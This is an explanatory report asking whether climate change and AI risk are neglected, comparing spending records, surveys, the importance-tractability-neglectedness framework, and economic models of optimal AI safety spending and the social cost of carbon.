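# Are climate change and AI risk neglected? Evidence from budgets, surveys and government action

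## What it means to call a problem neglected

Climate change is the long-term warming of the planet caused by greenhouse gas emissions. AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes catastrophic harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Advocates for action on each problem argue that it is neglected, meaning that it receives too little money, labour or political attention. Donors, governments and people choosing careers use this claim to decide where to put their effort.

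Recorded funding is far larger for climate change than for AI safety. Global climate finance, the public and private money invested in cutting emissions or adapting to warming, passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024, according to Climate Policy Initiative (2026). AI safety work is research, evaluation and policy work meant to reduce AI risk. The 2025 philanthropic grants for it listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) total about $570 million, excluding what companies and governments spend from their own budgets.

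Yet many climate scientists call the response to warming inadequate. When the Guardian newspaper surveyed experts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2024, almost three-quarters of the respondents blamed a lack of political will for the failure to tackle the problem, and one called the world's response "reprehensible", according to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024). Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, makes a different complaint. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the field is "underfunded relative to the scale of the risks". (The article is an appeal to donors, so its authors had a reason to put the case strongly.)

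The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses published climate research for the world's governments, but it does no original research. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) notes that the panel uses emission scenarios to describe possible futures but assigns them no probabilities, so several research teams and newspapers have asked IPCC authors how likely they think each future is.

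### Three meanings of neglect

The scientists and the funder can both be right, because "neglected" has at least three meanings. Absolute neglect means few resources go to a problem, whatever its size. Neglect relative to stakes means a problem gets fewer resources per unit of expected harm than other problems do. The stakes are this expected harm, which is how bad the possible outcomes would be, weighted by how likely they are. A shortfall is the gap between what people spend and what they should spend according to a model or a target.

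Suppose a town faces three hazards: a river that floods, an ageing chemical store, and a few rabid foxes. The town's engineers have estimated the expected harm from each and the cost of the work they think is worth doing.

| Hazard | Expected harm a year | Spending a year | Spending per dollar of expected harm | Engineers' recommended spending | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| River | $50 million | $10 million | 20 cents | $15 million | $5 million |
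| Chemical store | $10 million | $500,000 | 5 cents | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Foxes | $100,000 | $50,000 | 50 cents | $50,000 | none |

The foxes get the least money, so they are the most neglected hazard in absolute terms, although the town has no reason to spend more on them. The chemical store is the most neglected relative to its stakes. The river gets about 95% of the town's safety budget but still has by far the largest shortfall. A councillor who says "we neglect the river" and one who says "we neglect the chemical store" can both be right, because the first may mean the size of the shortfall and the second may mean spending relative to stakes.

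Climate change has a large shortfall by more than one measure, though the measures are of different kinds. Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, estimate that the investment needed by 2035 is $6.2 trillion a year or more, about three times the present flow. This is the lowest figure from all the scenarios they examined, and they describe it as a lower bound on need, not as a target.

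Political targets come chiefly from the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty whose member governments meet at a yearly summit. They adopted the Paris Agreement on limiting warming in 2015, and at the 2024 summit they agreed to raise finance for developing countries to at least $1.3 trillion a year by 2035. *The Roadmap to $1.3 Trillion in Climate Finance* (Silverwood-Cope, 2026) cites an estimate that only around $200 billion reached those countries in 2025, and adds that the true figure is probably higher. These targets reflect what governments could agree on, which may not match what any model recommends.

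The case for calling AI risk neglected rests mostly on how little is spent on it relative to the stakes, and experts dispute how large those stakes are. It also depends on which spending is compared. Coefficient Giving compared philanthropic funding for the two causes and found that climate received roughly 20 times as much as AI safety. Total climate finance is about 3,500 times AI safety philanthropy, but that comparison includes all sources of funding for climate and only philanthropy for AI safety.

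### From neglect to the value of the next dollar

A donor choosing between the river and the chemical store wants to know how much good the next dollar would do, which none of the three meanings gives directly. Economists call this the marginal return, as distinct from the average return on all the money spent so far. The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework is a way of estimating the marginal return. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, devised the framework, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, developed the quantitative version set out in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

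The derivation takes a few lines of calculus. Let I be the value of solving the whole problem, and let p(R) be the share of the problem that people solve when they devote resources R to it, so that p runs from 0 to 1. The good done is then I × p(R). The extra good from a small extra amount of resources is the slope of that curve:

marginal return = I × dp/dR

This is already a complete answer for anyone who knows the slope. Usually nobody does, so the framework splits the slope into two parts that people find easier to judge. Write R₀ for the present level of resources and measure everything as a multiple of it, r = R/R₀, so that r = 1 today and r = 2 after a doubling. By the chain rule,

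dp/dR = dp/dr × dr/dR = dp/dr × 1/R₀

The term dp/dr, taken at r = 1, is tractability, or T. It is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. If T is 0.2, a 1% increase in the budget solves about 0.2% of the problem. The term 1/R₀ is neglectedness, which is high when present resources are low. Putting the pieces together gives

marginal return = I × T × 1/R₀

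So far the formula assumes nothing about the world, because R₀ appears once inside T and once in the denominator, and the two cancel. If returns were constant, so that every dollar solved the same share of the problem, a tenfold larger budget would come with a tenfold larger T, and the marginal return would not depend on neglectedness. The formula is useful as a shortcut only if T stays roughly steady while R₀ varies.

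Logarithmic returns are the case in which it does. Suppose that each doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress, which in symbols is p(R) = k ln R + c for some constants k and c. The slope of this curve is k/R, and therefore T = k at every level of spending and

marginal return = k × I/R

With logarithmic returns, and with k the same for two problems, the marginal return is proportional to I/R, the stakes divided by the resources. That is neglect relative to stakes under another name, and it is the reason why people who accept the assumption treat that meaning of neglect as the important one. (80,000 Hours defines tractability slightly differently, as the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Under logarithmic returns that share is k times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69k, so rankings come out the same.)

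In the invented town, I/R is 20 for the chemical store, 5 for the river and 2 for the foxes. If the three hazards were equally tractable, the next dollar would do four times as much good at the store as at the river. But suppose the store needs a few new valves and little else would help, so doubling its budget would remove only a tenth as large a share of the hazard as doubling the river's budget would. Adjusting for this lowers the store's figure from 20 to 2, and the next dollar would do more good at the river. A low budget is therefore a reason to look at a problem more closely, but low tractability can outweigh it.

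The ratio is also misleading if I and R describe different problems. 80,000 Hours warns that the two must be judged together, and that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. An analyst who counts only the harm from extreme warming, but divides it by all the money spent on solar farms and electric cars, will make climate work look worse than it is. The same mistake is possible with AI, because "AI safety" can mean anything from preventing human extinction to reducing rudeness in chatbots.

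### Why returns might be logarithmic

The assumption is convenient, but there is also an argument for it. Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed it in *The law of logarithmic returns*, an essay for Oxford University's former Future of Humanity Institute, as a rough rule for any field that contains many separate problems, such as a branch of science or a programme of lobbying for related policies. The argument, given in a companion essay, rests on the premises that the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with similar numbers at each order, and that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones.

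Suppose ten problems cost $1 million each to solve, another ten cost $2 million each, another ten cost $4 million each, and so on. Researchers who start with the easiest spend $10 million on the first batch, $20 million on the second and $40 million on the third. Each batch delivers about the same benefit but costs twice as much as the one before, so the budget has to roughly double for each equal step of progress.

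Because nobody knows in advance exactly how hard each problem is, Cotton-Barratt also tested the logarithmic rule under other ways of working. The opposite extreme from perfect foresight is to spread effort equally over every open problem at once. In a simple model of this approach with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, while the logarithmic rule predicts 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. The rule is fairly accurate in the middle of a field's life and less accurate when few problems remain.

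Some real data fit the rule. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should rise in a straight line over time. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries follow this pattern. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has also followed a roughly straight line while spending on drug research grew exponentially. Other causes could produce the same line, as Cotton-Barratt concedes for drugs.

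When comparing a mature field with a young one, the exceptions to the rule matter more than how well it fits overall. Cotton-Barratt says returns may be higher than the rule predicts at the start of a field and lower near the end. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. Quadrupling resources halves the marginal return under a square-root law but cuts it to a quarter under a logarithmic one. If AI safety behaves like a new field, its marginal return should fall more slowly than I/R implies as funding grows. The evidence is thin, since a count of notable contributors is an uncertain measure of progress.

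The argument also does not cover fields in which one discovery would matter more than all the others combined, because progress there comes in a jump. Some researchers see AI safety this way. Before it is solved, a single problem of unknown difficulty can still have approximately logarithmic expected returns, but the curve then reflects uncertainty about when the breakthrough will come.

80,000 Hours considers logarithmic returns the most likely pattern for whole problem areas. The philosophers Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder wanted a version of the framework that did not depend on diminishing returns. According to the reference article *ITN framework*, they replaced neglectedness with "leverage", the effect of existing work on the value of additional work. Critics have proposed estimating the marginal return directly, without the three factors.

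### What the evidence can and cannot answer

Filling in the formula, or even deciding which meaning of neglect applies, takes several kinds of evidence. Economic models estimate how much a society should spend, given assumptions about damage, probability and the value of future lives, so they are one source of the benchmark needed to identify a shortfall. Records of spending and staffing give R. These records can be enough to establish absolute neglect, but establishing neglect relative to the stakes also requires an estimate of the stakes.

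Spending is a rough guide to priorities, though. Households put $332 billion into electric cars, heat pumps and similar goods in 2024, and Abraham and colleagues count all of it as climate finance, but many of those buyers may just have wanted a car that was cheaper to run. Falling prices also make spending harder to interpret. The cost of solar electricity fell by around 90% between 2010 and 2024, so a flat budget can buy a growing amount of clean power.

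80,000 Hours deals with mixed motives by separating direct effort, which is aimed at the problem, from indirect effort, which helps incidentally, and it usually counts only direct effort as R. But its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) puts annual climate funding at "over a trillion dollars", which must include a great deal of ordinary commercial investment.

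Counts of research papers and news stories can show whether researchers and editors are paying more or less attention to a subject. They don't measure how much useful research is produced, since a thousand papers may contain one useful result or fifty.

Surveys of scientists can provide what budgets don't, an informed opinion of how likely and how bad the outcomes are, which is needed to estimate I. They are weaker evidence on whether the world is doing enough. Respondents give up nothing by answering that governments should do "more". A scientist who wants a tenth more spending and one who wants ten times as much can both give that answer, and it would probably remain popular after either increase. Questions that force a choice between problems, or that specify a sum and who would pay it, are more informative. Surveys of policymakers have the same weakness, but they can show which problems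 leaders rank above others, and how far leaders' beliefs about the stakes differ from those of scientists.

The record of government action covers laws, treaties, budgets and new institutions. For AI, the institutions include AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and study how to make them safer. Britain founded the first in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. A new institute is evidence that a government has noticed a problem, but it costs little compared with a carbon tax or a rule that delays a profitable product. Measures that impose costs on voters or firms are better evidence of priorities, if governments enforce them.

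## Economic models of how much should be spent

Economists work out how much a society should spend on reducing a danger by putting a price on the harm. They recommend spending until the next dollar buys only a dollar's worth of protection. For AI risk, the relevant price is the value of a statistical life, because the feared harm is mass death. For climate change, it is the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

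### The price of a small risk of death

The value of a statistical life is what a group of people would together pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current official figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. American agencies infer the value mainly from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, and European agencies more often ask people directly, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

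These methods measure small risks to individuals. Applying the result to a 1% chance that everyone dies is an extrapolation, partly because people would run out of income long before they could pay for large reductions in risk at the same rate.

Governments also disagree about when to use such prices. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, saying past estimates gave "a false sense of precision", according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). Economists replied in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that such analysis has always involved uncertainty, and defended the value of a statistical life as the best method available.

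### Jones's model of AI spending

The economist Charles Jones of Stanford University applied this price to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only human extinction, which is narrower than AI risk as a whole. His basic sum uses a rounded $10 million for a life:

1% risk of death × $10 million = $100,000 per person

Removing a one-percentage-point risk of death would be worth more than a full year's income to the average American. Income per person is about $85,000 a year, and at $14.2 million a life, removing the risk would be worth $142,000. A year's income spread over the 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives is roughly 5–10% of income each year. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right budget also depends on how much of it the money would remove.

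Jones supports the sum by comparing AI with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to avoid that risk, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high. The comparison shows that a rich country will bear such a cost when people are visibly dying, but Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

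His model replaces the comparison with an explicit choice. One person stands for society, has an income of y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of T years, the catastrophe either happens or never will. The chance that it happens is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α sets how quickly money removes it. The person should keep spending until the consumption given up is worth as much as the added safety:

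u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, V is the value of the life that would be saved, and β discounts that value for delay.

In his baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values the rest of an average American's life at 180 years of consumption and gives no weight to future generations. The table shows his results when he changes one assumption at a time.

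| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year |
| --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in about 65%, which is the basis for his main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

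The optimal budget is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones gives an approximate test, which multiplies the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5) by the number of years (10) and by the value of eliminating the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6). The baseline product is 3, and spending is worthwhile only if the product exceeds 1. The product falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1%, or to 0.6 if spending is a fifth as effective, so either change brings the optimal budget to zero.

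A simple cost-benefit check of the baseline is less favourable to spending than the model is. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $88,000. In return, the risk of death falls from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy appears to come from the units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of only one of the ten years of spending. If all ten years are counted, the product in Jones's test has to exceed 10, and the baseline no longer justifies any spending. A risk of 5%, close to the median answer in surveys of AI researchers, would still justify spending about 8% of GDP a year.

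Nobody has measured the two most important inputs to these models, the probability of an AI catastrophe and the effect of spending on AI safety. The probability is a judgement, since there have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. The effect of spending is even harder to estimate, because no country has ever spent 1% of GDP on AI safety.

The results also depend on how quickly returns to spending diminish. In Jones's formula, the first dollar removes only slightly more risk than a dollar spent when the budget is already 1% of GDP. If returns are logarithmic, early dollars reduce risk far more than later ones, and some spending is always worthwhile. Optimal spending is zero in a third of Jones's runs, but this depends partly on his formula, so it is weak evidence against modest increases from today's low level.

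Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger from AI, even if the risk were as low as the lowest estimates from AI experts. This figure is the value of complete safety, because they compare a risky AI with one that is certain to be safe. A sensible budget could be much lower if money buys only a little safety. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions the premise that an AI with the wrong goals would harm people, and argues that economists should first ask whether it would have an incentive to.

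### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Much of the philosophical case for preventing extinction rests on the vast number of people who might live in the future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think this argument is a poor guide for democratic governments, because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. They argue that the tests governments already apply to road safety and pollution are enough to justify spending much more on prevention.

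They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they propose a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They put its cost at less than $400 billion and assume that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in a few steps:

- With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
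- Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected deaths avoided.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

Americans alive today would receive about 80% of the $646 billion benefit, or $517 billion, so the package would be worth its cost even if benefits to later generations were ignored. Counting the full $646 billion, it would break even if it cut risk by about 0.06 percentage points.

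This calculation does not use the overall probability of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley estimate, based mostly on the philosopher Toby Ord's subjective estimates, that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of the three kinds of catastrophe this decade. That makes a cut of 0.1 percentage points seem achievable. The size of the cut is their own judgement, which they illustrate by imagining many worlds like this one and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

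The pandemic measures have firmer support. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have struck about once a century, and by one estimate Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly risk of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost.

AI accounts for very little of Shulman and Thornley's package, up to $10 billion over the decade. That figure is a rough costing of research and governance work, and they do not claim it is optimal. Jones's benchmark, 1% of American GDP, is about $280 billion every year. Philanthropic grants for AI safety in 2025 totalled about $570 million, which is 0.2% of Jones's benchmark but more than half of a year's share of the $10 billion. The two papers also assume very different returns. In Jones's baseline, spending 1% of GDP for ten years, about $2.8 trillion, would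 lower the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect three times the reduction, across three kinds of catastrophe, for a seventh of the money. Together the papers make a reasonable case that AI safety is underfunded, but they leave the size of the shortfall uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

### The social cost of carbon

Climate economists have more data. Their main tool is the integrated assessment model, which combines simple models of the economy and the climate. The modeller projects population, income and emissions, calculates the resulting temperatures, and uses a "damage function" to convert those temperatures into monetary losses. A discount rate then converts future losses into their present value. The social cost of carbon is the difference in total discounted losses when the modeller reruns the model with one extra tonne of carbon dioxide.

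To find the optimal carbon price, the modeller adds the cost of cutting emissions to the model and searches for the emissions path that leaves people best off. On that path, the carbon price equals the social cost of carbon at every date. If one more tonne does $100 of damage, a cut is worth making only if it costs less than $100 a tonne. The result is a price per tonne, so total spending depends on how many tonnes firms and households can cut for less than that price.

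The discount rate has a large effect because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. The table shows what $1,000 of future damage is worth today.

| Discount rate | Damage in 10 years | Damage in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $820 | $138 |
| 3% | $744 | $52 |
| 7% | $508 | $1 |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% cuts the present value of harm ten years away by less than half, but it divides that of harm a century away by about 120. Discounting therefore matters far less to the AI calculations, where the danger is a decade or two away.

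Economists often calculate the discount rate with the formula r = ρ + ηg. The term ρ is how much less a loss counts only because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With growth of 2% and η equal to 1, the rate is 2% if ρ is zero and 3% if ρ is 1%. The economist Nicholas Stern argues that ρ should be zero or close to it, because a person's date of birth has no moral importance. The Heritage Foundation's *Social Cost of Carbon* argues for a rate of 7%, the long-run return on American shares, because money invested elsewhere might leave future people better off than money spent on climate. Market data can inform this dispute but can't determine how much people today owe to future generations.

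Official American estimates of the social cost of carbon have changed with each administration. Kemp and Van Doren (2025) list $42 a ton under Barack Obama, $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term, and $190 under Joe Biden, and they attribute much of the change to discount rates. Another ethical choice, whether to count damage abroad, also contributed. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States, while Biden's included damage in other countries. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a critic of the higher values, adds that the newer estimates cover 300 years instead of about a century.

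Academic estimates also vary widely. An article in Resources, the magazine of the institute Resources for the Future, reported a central value of $185 a ton, with a 90% range of $44 to $413.

Recent revisions have mostly raised estimates of the social cost of carbon. *Meta-emulation* (Tol, 2025) uses a large database of published results to estimate what the social cost would be if modellers' assumptions matched specialist research on climate impacts, discounting and risk aversion. The resulting value is higher than the literature reports. In January 2026, researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography raised their estimate from $51 to $97.2 a ton by including damage to the oceans, according to Good Morning America's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026). The measure remains politically contested. A 2025 report for the US Department of Energy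 suggested that it rests on arbitrary assumptions, and economists writing for Harvard's Salata Institute (2025) replied that the report ignored a decade of peer-reviewed evidence on damages.

In older integrated assessment models, 3°C of warming typically reduces world GDP by a few percent. A 2024 study in *Nature* projected a loss of 62% by 2100, based on four decades of data from about 1,600 regions. Critics then found that faulty figures for Uzbekistan in 1995–1999 had skewed the result. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell to 23%, as Woodward and Ballard (2025) reported in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*. The authors withdrew the paper in December 2025 and plan to submit a new version, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). By then, a network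 of central banks and financial supervisors had built the findings into its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

Climate economists can test their damage estimates against records, which is how critics caught this error. But the records cover warming of about a degree, and projecting losses from much larger warming still takes judgement. The usual contrast between a climate result based on data and an AI result based on guesswork is therefore only partly right.

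The most severe outcomes are the hardest to include in economic models. Martin and Pindyck (2015) point out in *Averting Catastrophes* that most estimates of the social cost of carbon focus on likely outcomes and leave out unlikely disasters. In their own rough calculation, a climate catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of arriving each year and would cut consumption by 20% on average. A higher η gives much more weight to losses that leave people very poor, so society would give up 4.8% of its consumption to remove this threat if η is 2, and 18% if η is 4.

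Where emitters pay nothing for their emissions, and no regulation or subsidy has the same effect, any positive social cost of carbon means that society is cutting emissions too little. Nearly all the estimates are positive, but they imply different amounts of further action. A carbon price of $7 would justify little beyond the cheapest measures, while a price of $190 would justify rebuilding much of the energy system. The estimates also do not directly support the figure of $6.2 trillion a year in needed investment, which comes from climate scenarios rather than from weighing costs against damage.

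### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

All these calculations consider one danger, or one package of measures, and hold the rest of the budget fixed. Martin and Pindyck showed that this can give the wrong answer when the sums are large. In their simplest example, two future catastrophes are each certain to halve consumption unless people avert them. Averting either one alone is worth 40% of consumption and costs 35%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, so it seems that society should pay for both.

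But averting both is worth only 60% of consumption, not 80%. Averting the second catastrophe therefore adds 20 points to the 40% that averting one is worth. Those 20 points are 33% of the consumption left after a 40% sacrifice, which is less than the second project's cost of 35%, so society does best by averting exactly one. Each sacrifice makes people poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. The second threat also has an opposite effect, because it makes averting the first more valuable. If only one catastrophe threatened, averting it would be worth 33% instead of 40%, since people would be richer in the future and could better bear the loss.

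Martin and Pindyck then applied the method to seven dangers, not including AI, using numbers they call rough. With η at 2, society should avert five of them but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes, even though averting the climate catastrophe is worth 4.8% of consumption and costs 4%. With η at 4, society should avert all of them, including the climate catastrophe, except bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

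The same logic applies to Jones's figures. A country that spent 15.8% of its GDP on AI safety would have less left for everything else, so a costly climate programme that had looked worthwhile might no longer be. Separate estimates of large shortfalls therefore can't simply be added together. This is much less of a problem for small changes. An extra billion dollars for either cause would barely alter a large country's total consumption, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is adequate for deciding whether to spend it.

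## Money spent on climate change

Climate Policy Initiative, an analysis and advisory organisation, publishes the fullest record of spending on climate change and has refined it for more than a decade. In the latest edition, climate finance totals $2.01 trillion for 2024, twice the 2019 level, and Climate Policy Initiative (2026) estimates $2.1 trillion for 2025.

Growth has slowed sharply, from 30% in 2021 to 22% in 2022, 16% in 2023, 6% in 2024 and an estimated 2–3% in 2025. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so real growth in 2025 may have been close to zero. The 2025 estimate is provisional because only five of the 22 datasets used were complete for that year, and Abraham and colleagues filled most of the gaps with growth rates from other sources. They report that investment in large solar farms and onshore wind fell, mainly because of a drop in China, where the government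 was reforming how renewable power is priced. Electric cars made up most of the overall increase.

### What the total counts

Abraham and colleagues count only new money. They exclude sales of existing assets, to avoid counting the same wind farm twice, and guarantees and insurance, which may never pay out. They also exclude nuclear power, and they leave out nearly all spending on electricity grids because it is hard to tell whether a particular power line serves renewables.

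Climate finance totals count spending by what it buys, whatever the buyer's reasons. Small-scale solar, for example, accounted for 86% of Pakistan's climate finance in 2024. Such systems appeal to households and firms in developing countries where the grid is unreliable and electricity is expensive. Ethiopia moved to stop importing petrol and diesel cars that year, largely because of its fuel import bill. Counting these purchases makes sense for tracking the energy transition, since a solar panel displaces the same amount of fossil fuel regardless of why it was bought.

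Energy security is another motive for investing in cleaner energy. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projects in *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* that around $2.2 trillion of the world's $3.4 trillion of energy investment in 2026 will go to cleaner options such as renewables, nuclear power, grids and storage. The IEA's director says countries are responding to the Middle East conflict by diversifying their supplies, which for some means more coal, oil and gas.

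Estimates of climate finance depend heavily on how they count electric cars. Battery-electric vehicles accounted for about $400 billion in 2024, which was nearly 80% of transport finance and a fifth of all climate finance. Abraham and colleagues count the full price of each car, whereas the IEA counts mainly the extra cost over a conventional model. If an electric car costs $30,000 and a similar petrol car costs $28,000, the purchase adds $30,000 to Abraham and colleagues' total and $2,000 to the IEA's. If the electric car's price then falls to $28,000, the purchase adds $28,000 to the first total and nothing to the second. Many electric models in China already cost no more than similar petrol cars.

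The two organisations' totals for 2024 are almost the same, at $2.01 trillion and (without fossil fuels) $2.03 trillion, largely by coincidence. The IEA includes $388 billion for grids and $72 billion for nuclear power. Abraham and colleagues have higher figures for transport and renewable power and include adaptation, which the IEA does not.

Totals from different editions of the same report are not comparable either. In 2024, Climate Policy Initiative put climate finance for 2022 at $1.46 trillion. It has since revised that figure to $1.63 trillion, after new data and changes of method. Comparing the old 2022 figure with the new estimate for 2024 would give growth of 38% over two years, while the consistent series shows 23%.

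### Who provides the money

Private sources provided 62% of climate finance in 2023 and 2024, up from about 48% in 2019 and 2020. In 2024, banks and other commercial lenders and investors supplied $572 billion, households about $332 billion and companies $327 billion. About 85% of all climate finance came from within the country where it was spent.

In 2024, large solar plants produced electricity 41% more cheaply than the cheapest fossil alternative, so a bank can finance one purely for the return. But governments helped create these markets through subsidies, tax credits, building standards and carbon prices, and some of the private spending is a response to those policies. The account cannot show how much of that spending would have happened without the policies.

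Public money also does not always go to areas that private investors neglect. Around 80% of public finance for clean energy in 2024 went to wind and solar power, which are already commercially viable in many places. Abraham and colleagues recommend moving public funds towards grids, project preparation and access to energy, where private investors face more obstacles.

### How large is the shortfall?

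Climate Policy Initiative's *Top-down climate finance needs* also estimates the investment needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. In the scenarios it uses, mitigation needs average $7.8 trillion a year until 2030 and $9 trillion a year from 2031 to 2035. Mitigation finance in 2024 was $1.9 trillion, about a quarter of the average need up to 2030. If it kept growing at 15% a year, the average rate since 2019, it would reach the lowest estimate of need, $6.2 trillion, by 2033. At 2024's growth rate of 7%, that would take ten years longer.

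The estimates come from other institutions' published scenarios. Climate Policy Initiative's *Assessing Top-Down Climate Finance Needs* (2025) gives an example of how the scenarios are combined. If three sources put the annual need for renewables at $150 billion, $350 billion and $300–450 billion, the range is $150–450 billion and the average is about $292 billion. Adding up the figures for each sector gives the totals for mitigation.

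These totals may not match any single scenario. A model with low investment in transport may rely on deeper and more expensive cuts elsewhere, so adding the lowest figure for every sector could give a total below that of any model. The totals could also be too high, because many of the models cover mainly capital spending and leave out changes in policy and behaviour that might reduce the need for it.

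Climate investment of $1.9 trillion a year is $5.9 trillion short of the $7.8 trillion needed for a 1.5°C path. This gap is larger than the extra cost of meeting the target, because part of the money would replace investment that would otherwise go into coal mines, oil fields and petrol cars. Fossil fuels alone received about $1.2 trillion in 2024. Much of the new investment would also earn a return, so the gap is a poor guide to how much poorer people would be if they closed it.

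The size of the gap also depends on the temperature target, and a weaker target makes it smaller. All of these estimates assume a limit of 1.5°C. Climate Policy Initiative also adds up what countries say they need to carry out their national climate plans. That total is "materially lower" because the plans together are too weak to meet the 1.5°C limit. It is also incomplete, since mainly developing countries publish costs for their plans.

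A weaker target would reduce the investment gap by a larger share than it reduces the investment needed, because present spending is subtracted from the need. If a weaker target required half as much investment, $3.9 trillion a year, the gap would fall by two-thirds, from $5.9 trillion to $2 trillion. The $3.9 trillion is hypothetical, because Climate Policy Initiative publishes no estimate for a target such as 2°C. It has asked modellers to develop alternatives to the 1.5°C scenarios. Until they do, its figures show that investment is far below what 1.5°C requires, but not how much of the shortfall would remain under a less ambitious goal.

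### Money meant to solve the problem

No estimate includes only money spent mainly to deal with climate change, but several smaller budgets come closer to this than the $2 trillion total.

Public spending on energy research and development has fallen since its peak in 2023. Governments spent an estimated $55 billion in 2025, according to the IEA, 2% less than in 2024. Part of the fall reflects the timing of large European grants for demonstration projects, which inflated the 2023 figure. Cuts in the United States also contributed. The federal energy research budget shrank by 8% in 2025, and the government paused or cancelled some spending it had already budgeted, which left some researchers and project developers short of money.

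Public energy research in the IEA's member countries amounts to about 0.05% of GDP. It was about 0.1% after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when governments wanted to reduce their dependence on imported oil, according to the IEA's *A critical driver of energy progress*. Private funding has not made up the difference lately. Companies increased their energy research by just 1% in 2024, the slowest growth since 2015, and venture capital for energy start-ups fell in 2025, according to the trade publication Enlit.

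The $55 billion is an imperfect measure of climate research. It includes energy research that isn't aimed at cutting emissions, and it counts demonstration projects only where governments report them. A significant part of the Chinese total comes from state-owned companies, and other countries might class that money as corporate spending.

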